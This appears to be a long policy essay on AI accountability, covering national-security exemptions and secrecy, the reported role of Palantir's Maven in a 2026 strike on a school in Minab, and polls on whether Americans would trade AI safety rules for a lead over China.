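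The argument about competition with China is weaker against rules on the use of AI. A law that covers every hiring program sold in Colorado applies to Chinese and American suppliers alike. The White House's complaint about "restrictions that their international competitors do not face" therefore fits a limit on training in California much better than protections for job applicants in Colorado.

### Enforcement during a race

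The administration that told states not to burden AI companies has imposed severe restrictions itself. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Bullock reports that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The government had found a security risk that it considered more important than keeping an American product on sale.

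In July the FTC proposed to override state laws like Colorado's. But in October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

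Talk of a race with China has therefore not stopped the federal government from holding AI companies accountable, but the administration has resisted letting 50 states do the same. For the companies, federal enforcement can be harsher and less predictable than a state law. Bullock criticises the Fable order because the government improvised it from powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. A state law can give people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly a right to an explanation or a test, while a federal investigation depends on which cases officials choose to pursue.

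## How national security secrecy limits accountability

When officials treat a system as a matter of national security, it may be entirely exempt from rules that protect people, even though those rules remain in force. Secrecy can also keep the facts from auditors, journalists and courts, and leave scrutiny to bodies that meet in private.

### Exemptions in European and American rules

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that organisations of any type sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A private company that builds a system only for an intelligence service is therefore exempt along with the service.

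The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, an exempt system becomes subject to the rules if anyone uses it for civilian purposes or policing, even temporarily. If a company sells the same face-recognition program to a spy agency and a police force, the program must meet the Act's requirements, although the spy agency's use stays exempt. In 2020, in cases about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a measure is not exempt from EU law merely because a state adopted it to protect national security.

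Even systems without an exemption can be hidden from the public. Developers and agencies must register high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control in a part of the EU database that is open to regulators but not to the public, so a person flagged by one of these systems can't look it up.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for civilian agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. An American civilian agency using a risk score like the Dutch one would have to meet these requirements.

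The memorandum does not cover AI inside a "national security system". Federal law includes in that category systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, and any system that officials must protect as classified. Classifying a system can therefore exempt it from the civilian rules as well as hide it.

Joe Biden issued separate rules for national security systems in October 2024. They banned some uses, such as profiling people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They also required agencies to assess risks and to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of high-impact uses. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a review of measures taken under Biden's AI order, which had called for these rules.

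A Pentagon directive from 2023 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. A program that recommends targets to a human is not an autonomous weapon under that directive, so it doesn't need this review. The American rules described here are all executive policy, which a president or defence secretary can change without asking Congress. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 that would bring a new era of American dominance.

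### Classification, contracts and courts

Under a 2009 executive order, American officials may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify it to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check their reasons. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records.

That act also protects companies' confidential business information. Even if the Pentagon declassified a targeting program's error rate, the supplier could object to releasing its code or test methods. The contract may also be partly confidential, though it can determine whether the company or the government was supposed to catch a particular mistake.

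Courts could in principle make the government disclose some of this, but secrecy makes it even harder for American plaintiffs to show the injury they need for standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and rights groups challenged a surveillance law. The Supreme Court dismissed their case by 5 votes to 4, largely because they could not show that the government, which kept the names of its targets secret, had intercepted their calls or was about to.

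Plaintiffs who can show an injury may still be unable to get the evidence they need. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft and asked for the accident report. The air force said that releasing it would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board. Foreign victims of an American strike have even less chance of success, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

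Judges sometimes examine whether a national security claim is justified. In August 2026, a federal judge permanently blocked the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ruled the designation illegal and baseless, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026). Because the designation named Anthropic publicly, the company could prove that the government had acted against it, which someone on a secret watch list usually can't do.

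Governments can also disclose secrets when it suits them. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the Trump administration defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in court by saying that his company's AI had helped the military carry out strikes on Iran. Members of Congress who asked about the role of other AI tools in the same war got no public answer.

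### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national security lawyer, describes a further problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The inner box is an AI model whose reasoning even its users may be unable to follow, and the outer box is the secret institution that uses it.

Secret institutions normally ask the public to trust insiders, such as government lawyers and members of intelligence committees. An insider can ask an analyst why a building is on a target list and judge whether the answer is good enough. But if the analyst relied on a model that gives no usable reasons, the insider can't get a proper explanation either. Deeks argues that opaque models therefore weaken oversight by the few people whom secrecy still allows to ask questions.

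Secrecy makes faults in military AI harder to find. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The military could discover this with the right tests, but according to the paper, no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI, and certification procedures still assume conventional weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fear that governments will bring university laboratories under military classification rules and restrict what they publish, which would leave fewer outside researchers able to look for such faults. Paul Lushenko works at the US Army War College, so these concerns aren't limited to opponents of military AI.

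Using a complex system can also spread responsibility thinly across many people. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders each contribute to an AI-assisted strike, but none bears full responsibility for it. The paper is strongly partisan and treats this arrangement as a way to evade accountability, although responsibility can fragment without anyone intending it. Cooper and colleagues describe the same difficulty with ordinary civilian software.

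### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian officials say that more than 175 children and teachers died.

The physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the attack. At least one American Tomahawk cruise missile appears to have hit the cluster of buildings, according to The Business Standard's *Visual Investigation*. Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no American official offered evidence for this. The American military has said that the attack "correlated" with its own strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which does not amount to admitting responsibility.

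The school was not hard to identify. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016. The school also had its own website.

US officials have openly acknowledged using AI in the war on Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

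Only unnamed officials have described what Maven did in this strike. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) drew on two of them to describe a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account, which came from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's internal review.

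By their account, American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some users expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

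This account is detailed and fits the satellite images. But it depends on anonymous officials whom the public can't question, and officials involved in a disaster may prefer to blame software, or the colleagues who trusted it. The account also doesn't show that Maven's AI misread anything, since the error the officials describe was an out-of-date entry that any analyst could have understood. In Deeks's terms, the outer box seems to have done more than the inner one to keep the public from learning what happened. The inner box may have contributed in a more ordinary way, since people who don't know what a program checks can easily assume it checks everything.

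A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Another person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies. Both of the spokesperson's claims could still be true, because the contract may not have required such a check even though Palantir was able to build one.

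Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If so, secrecy can keep a supplier from learning how its product contributed to a harm. Amodei's assurance that a human decides also leaves open how much time and what information that person had.

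### Who asked, and what they were told

The main actor at Minab is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region and answers to Hegseth. Palantir, a second actor, answers mainly to its customer, the Pentagon. Several forums have tried to get an explanation from the Pentagon.

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what role Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon cited its continuing investigation and gave no public answer. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a repeat (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing.

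The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed its review of the intelligence behind the strike. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

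In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". They had written to the US government three times without getting a reply, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The investigators had no power to make American officials hand over Maven's records.

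The accountability relation that Bovens describes broke down because the Pentagon gave no public explanation to any of the many forums that questioned it. The clearest reported consequence is the change to Palantir's software, and the source for that is an unnamed person. Without the report, people outside the government can't tell what Maven displayed, who approved the target or whether anybody was disciplined.

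### The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy have a strong argument for withholding technical details. If an enemy learns which signs lead a program to recommend a building as a target, it can hide those signs at a missile depot or fake them elsewhere. Details about the underlying intelligence could expose an informant or a method of interception. A state that thinks it is in an AI race also worries that its rival will copy whatever it publishes.

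Maven's error rates show how accountability can conflict with secrecy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026, Military Times) reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and they may not describe the version in use two years later. They would help a legislator decide whether commanders trusted Maven too much, but an enemy could also use them to time equipment movements for bad weather.

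The argument is much weaker for the kind of information the senators requested. Iran already knows where the school was and what hit it. Officials could disclose in an unclassified summary that the database was out of date and that nobody rechecked the entry, without revealing how Maven ranks targets. An ongoing investigation can justify some delay, because early publication could influence witnesses or prejudice disciplinary cases, but it isn't a reason to choose a release date with an election in mind.

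### What closed bodies can see and compel

People who defend secrecy usually rely on inspectors general (internal watchdogs with some independence), legislative committees, legal reviews of weapons and the military's own testing to keep the military in check.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all the department's records, including classified ones | Documents, through subpoenas | The defence secretary can block some inquiries on security grounds, with notice to Congress |
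| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and documents | Testimony and documents, through subpoenas; conditions on funding | The majority party controls subpoenas, and members can't freely repeat secrets |
| Legal review of weapons | A weapon's design and intended use | Changes or rejection before purchase | Reviewers don't check individual targets, and may not treat advisory software as a weapon |
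| Internal testing | The system itself, with realistic data | Little, since leaders can accept the risk | Testers depend on the department for staff and money |

An inspector general can publicly criticise even a defence secretary. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published a report finding that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned strike over Signal, a commercial messaging app. But Hegseth had declined to be interviewed for the report. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025 when he removed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

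Congressional committees have the strongest powers, but the Democrats who asked about Minab were in the minority and could only write letters. When Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, its committees will be able to subpoena the report. The administration could still resist, and members might get to read the findings only in a closed room.

A legal review assesses whether a weapon is lawful in its normal use. A Tomahawk that hit its assigned coordinates would pass, even if those were the coordinates of a school. Testing could have revealed that Maven didn't flag old records, if somebody had thought to test for it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half.

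The teams responsible for reducing civilian harm were probably best placed to notice the school. Torpey reports that the Pentagon had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They could have done so without disclosing anything to the public, so secrecy can't explain why the review didn't happen.

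Two former officials told O'Connor why the human check may be weak even when it exists. Steven Feldstein, once a senior State Department official, said operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions often caused civilian deaths, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm.

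Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest national security AI somewhat like covert action, for which the president must approve each operation and inform the intelligence committees. Legislators would then learn about a dangerous system earlier, without the information being disclosed to an enemy. The proposal depends on officials recognising which systems are dangerous, and a tool for sorting intelligence records might not have seemed dangerous before Minab. It would also leave victims without a role. Metcalf and colleagues want people harmed by a system to be able to press the regulator to act, but they can hardly do that if they aren't allowed to know what the regulator has found.

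### Controls aimed at the largest models

Security policy may also direct attention to the wrong systems. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise the belief that the danger of an AI system, such as a large language model (LLM), depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. Biden's 2023 order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figure. Officials like such thresholds because they can count chips and inspect data centres, whereas users' intentions are hard to measure.

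Many military systems are far below that threshold. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These models run on Nvidia devices roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the H200 chips whose sale to China was so controversial. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

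They also argue that the United States never defined the "weaponisation" it was trying to prevent, which made its controls easy to bargain away. When the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would withdraw its worldwide limits on chip exports, it cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy but did not discuss which weapons the limits were meant to stop. People in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America live with imported surveillance tools that no computing threshold covers.

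The argument shows that such thresholds are incomplete, but they still have some use. Large models such as Claude Mythos Preview can find serious software vulnerabilities, so size is a partial guide to one kind of danger. Gupta and Reddie's own definition of weaponisation, by contrast, is too broad. It includes any AI that someone intentionally uses to create "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which could cover software for translating documents or ordering spare parts.

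Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a narrower test. A military system would get extra oversight if it can't function without machine learning that carries risks such as misidentifying targets, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, even when a human gives the final order. Maven would probably qualify, regardless of how much computing power its developers had used. A review under this test would have to cover the system's input data as well as the model, because a perfectly accurate model could still have recommended the school if a record listed it as a military base.

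## Whether the public accepts fewer safeguards for a national lead

Securitisation depends on the audience's agreement. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want their country to lead in AI, but most also want safety rules even if the rules slow development. It is less clear whether they would accept losing the lead to China.

### The 2018 arms race experiment

The most direct test of how messages about an AI race affect the public dates from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report the results in *Artificial Intelligence*.

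All participants read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more. A second group read a nationalist message. It said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead, and it quoted a leaked official memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".

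The third group read that the two countries might rush out military systems they couldn't control, and that an accident could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. The message ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last group read the same text about accidents, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about AI's dangers and its possible benefits for the whole world.

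Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Message | Invest more in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
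| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| Risk of war | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Only the message about war had a clear effect, and it slightly reduced that support. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the study's online edition from the Center for the Governance of AI, gives the reduction as 27 per cent. The figure can't be in percentage points, because agreement fell by only three points and disagreement rose by six.

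Even this effect may be due to chance. The war message and the common humanity message were identical except for the final quotation, yet only one changed people's answers. The experiment also involved six comparisons (three messages, each tested on two statements). If no message had any effect, and each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be roughly one in four.

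The design is also limited because even the group that read no extra message had read about an arms race. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a few sentences rather than the effect of hearing about a race at all.

Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between their answers to the two statements, where −1 would mean that people always treated them as opposites. The correlation was −0.12 among those who had read about war.

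Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. The closest thing is an informal test, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, in which some of 42 members of a Telegram channel imagined a Chinese AI breakthrough before estimating the chances of cooperation. The sample was too small to settle anything. Better evidence that messages can change opinions about AI policy comes from research on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI's environmental effects, which lowered their support for regulation. So the weak results of 2018 may be due more to those particular messages than to how fixed people's views are.

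### How much Americans care about leading

In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent gave a score of at least 6 and 37 per cent gave a 10. The result looks much weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), where 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important.

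Most of that difference probably comes from where each organisation set its cutoff. Someone who answers 6 or 7 out of 10 might well choose "somewhat important" from Pew's list. Adding the 34 per cent who chose that answer brings Pew's total to 77 per cent, close to RAND's 72. The two polls therefore don't show that Americans came to care less about leading.

Pew found that leading was extremely or very important to 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats, and to 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over and 26 per cent of those under 30.

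Many Americans also doubt that their country has a lead to protect. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent called them equal and 33 per cent weren't sure. Comparisons of the two countries' models mostly put the United States some months ahead. The belief in China's strength predates DeepSeek. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Of those asked about China, 53 per cent rated its research "above average" or "best in the world", compared with 46 per cent of those asked about the United States.

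RAND's questions don't fully support its conclusion that the public shares the government's view of AI as a contest the country must win, because people can call many things important at once. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September, that asked about competing with China alongside other aims. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. According to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

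### What people would give up

In a 2018 survey, between 53 and 64 per cent of respondents rated each of 13 AI problems "very important" to manage, including bias in hiring software (57 per cent) and a US–China arms race (56 per cent). Respondents could call every problem important without giving anything up. To find out which goal people would put first, a pollster has to specify what they would give up for it.

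*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Both results come from the same sample, so at least 59 per cent must have held both views. These views are compatible because a person can want the United States to lead without accepting fewer rules to achieve that.

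Pollsters differed in which downside of safeguards they asked about. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked about slower development, as Gallup had. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports two surveys of registered voters by the polling company Change Research, one of 2,299 people in March 2025 and one of 2,702 people from 3 to 7 April 2026. In *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), the research company Public First asked whether slowing AI would be worth it if it let China take the lead.

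| Poll | Price named | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% would keep safety rules, 9% would put speed first |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% support independent safety standards, 9% oppose them |
| Swartz, March 2025 | Less competitive American companies | Majority for stricter rules |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
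| Public First, 2025 | China taking the lead | Americans "torn", across party lines |

Support for caution may weaken as the possible consequence gets closer to losing the AI race, but these polls also differ in the kind of caution they asked about. Public First asked about slowing AI down, while Change Research asked about stricter rules. A voter could want companies to test their models and still think a slowdown is pointless, and Public First found Americans equally divided over whether slowing AI was possible.

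Because the question includes the word "possibly", voters can also choose stricter rules without agreeing to give up the lead, if they doubt the rules would have that effect or think China is already ahead. The April 2026 result is therefore good evidence that the usual warning about China doesn't persuade most voters to reject regulation, but weaker evidence that they would knowingly accept second place. Pollsters could test this more precisely by telling people how far behind the country might fall and what that would mean for them, and then asking about one particular rule.

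### Seven countries

The broadest evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology companies), and whether the rules would be national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

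A proposal's aim mattered most, with people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. That gap includes the roughly 43 per cent of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, the figures imply that people chose the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time. This is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than Gallup's 80 to 9.

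The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. The preference was about as strong for warfare as for the workplace, even though people had just read that AI could bring a battlefield advantage. But the proposals didn't mention a rival country or the loss of a lead, so the study doesn't test the race narrative directly.

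Rivalry may have more influence on views about cooperation. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. A Fox News (2026) poll in May found American voters similarly divided, with 51 per cent wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanting to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and a similar share of Republicans chose independence.

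### Who asks, and in what words

Groups with an interest in the answer sponsored several of these polls. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents could therefore choose caution and national security together, an option that opponents of regulation say does not exist.

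*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll that the Human Artistry Campaign commissioned. The campaign's members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so they benefit if politicians believe guardrails are popular.

Gallup ran the poll with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which warns about losing to China. The group had little reason to want a result of 80% to 9% in favour of keeping the rules, which makes the finding more credible. Still, few people will oppose "rules for AI safety and data security", and Gallup didn't ask which rules respondents had in mind. Public First found that Americans supported many AI policies in the abstract but were less keen to put specific ones into effect now.

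A question with only two answers can also make opinion look firmer than it is, because it pushes unsure people to pick one. Gallup let people say they were unsure, and 11 per cent did.

Most of these questions are about safety in general, so they reveal little about whether people would give up the right to an explanation when software turns them down for a job. Gallup's question about who should test AI systems before release came closest to the idea of an outside forum. Of those asked, 72 per cent chose independent experts, 48 per cent the government and 37 per cent the companies themselves.

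### Leaders, voters and legislators

Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI, and Donald Trump talks about it often. He may have persuaded them, or he may be repeating what they already thought. One survey can't show which, and the 2018 experiment tested only one short text, so it didn't measure the effect of years of speeches from a politician people trust. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after a major speech, or by showing people the same warning about China, attributed to Trump, a Democrat or a technology executive, and comparing their reactions.

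Trump doesn't seem to have won over most of his own party on the speed of AI. About two weeks after he dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, AP-NORC found that 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Nobody knows how many would have said so if he had backed the slowdown.

It is just as hard to tell whether legislators follow public opinion. The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws fits the polls, but senators may have voted that way to protect their states' powers. By late November 2026 Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, despite large public majorities for independent safety standards. Legislators may also hear more from people who are less cautious than the average voter. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than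 others did.

Polls seldom show whether an issue decides anyone's vote. The Human Artistry Campaign says AI does decide votes, but the campaign would benefit if politicians believed that. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither, so many voters who want stricter rules may not see a party to vote for on the issue. Trump signed his order against state AI laws without needing a vote in Congress or majority support in the polls.

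## How accountability researchers answer the framing, and what their critics say

Even when polls show that most people favour safety rules, legislators need an answer to a company's warning that a particular rule will help China. Accountability researchers have replied to that warning in three ways. Some reject the idea of a race. Others accept that national security matters and argue that accountability improves it. Others focus on workers, research funding and industrial policy, and ask who would benefit from winning. Several researchers have used more than one of these replies, and each reply has a drawback.

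### Holding both countries to account

In *China in Global Tech Discourse*, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak introduce a series of AI Now Institute essays on common claims about Chinese technology. They object to debates about whether American or Chinese abuses are worse, which often end in "whataboutery", where each side answers a complaint by pointing to the other's conduct. They want actors in both countries to answer for their rights violations.

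They also think such debates hide the people in China who resist these abuses. Their examples are the public discussion of facial recognition in public spaces and housing complexes, and gig workers who speak out about gruelling conditions.

Some arguments can be answered without comparing countries. If a landlord's software wrongly rejects tenants in Ohio, a worse system in Shanghai doesn't make the rejections fair. But some decisions require a comparison, such as a government's choice between an American and a Chinese supplier. Opponents of regulation also argue that losing the lead to China would do more harm than a rule would prevent, and testing that claim means considering how bad a Chinese lead would be.

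It is also unclear who would hold both sides to account, since in Bovens's terms every actor needs a forum to answer to. A court in California can order Google to hand over documents, but it has almost no power over a Chinese police force. Foreign researchers can report what that police force does, but they can't impose consequences. Applying one standard to both countries will therefore produce much more accountability in the country with independent courts.

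### Suchman's six premises

Lucy Suchman, an emeritus professor at Lancaster University, disputes the reasons for wanting to win the AI competition at all. Her *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security* lists assumptions behind the National Security Commission's final report of March 2021. She has criticised military computing since the 1980s, when she and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto organised a group to oppose automating the command of nuclear weapons. She explained her objections at greater length in an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*.

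The commission assumed that national security comes from military advantage, and that military advantage comes from dominance in AI. Suchman doubts both assumptions. She told Hendrix that it was odd to describe the United States as vulnerable when it spent as much on defence as the next ten countries combined and had roughly 800 bases. She also thinks that pursuing dominance may create the hostility it is supposed to guard against. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* did call for a wider idea of national security, citing the pandemic and climate change, but it proposed "AI-enabled solutions" to those problems too, which lends some support to her point. Her figures are less useful against the commission's warnings about cyberattacks, because military bases don't protect targets such as hospital computers.

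Suchman then questions the commission's independence. Its members included current and former executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, people from the defence and intelligence agencies, and senior figures from universities with a lot of Pentagon funding. Eric Schmidt called them "a representative team of America". NSCAI says its 15 commissioners were nominated by Congress and the executive branch, worked in a bipartisan way and reached consensus. That answers a worry about party politics, but Suchman's worry is that members of both parties had an interest in more money for AI, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

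The commission also treated AI as a single, new technology. Suchman calls the term a convenient and saleable name for a collection of statistical methods. She recalls that Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, struggled to define AI for a reporter and fell back on the example of Netflix and Amazon recommendations. Those systems constantly receive fresh data, and a bad film suggestion harms nobody. Software can learn to recognise cats and dogs from labelled photographs because the categories are stable, but it is often uncertain whether somebody is a combatant, and a mistake can get people killed.

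Newer models have weakened this objection, since a system such as Claude Mythos Preview does much more than sort data into categories. The warning about combatants still holds, because skill at finding software flaws is not evidence that a model can tell combatants from civilians.

Another premise is that the United States cannot escape an arms race with China. Suchman replies that talk of arms races helps to produce them, much as Liu and Widder later argued about the reaction to DeepSeek. Such talk makes an investment seem necessary when it is a choice. She complains that the commission never discussed how to de-escalate. De-escalation would be hard, however. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes the Chinese government as extremely sceptical of arms control, with a poor record of keeping its commitments. Leading Chinese military strategists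 have claimed that the Soviet Union's concessions in arms talks contributed to its decline. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty limiting AI capabilities, but less of one to modest measures such as the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026.

Suchman also accuses the commission of treating every weakness in AI as a reason to spend more on it. By this reasoning, success and failure both justify more funding, so no result could count against building a system. She points to AI's history of failure in open and changing surroundings. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) does address such problems, with a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems and another on democratic values, including privacy. But those chapters would answer Suchman's objection only if they named a test result that should stop a project.

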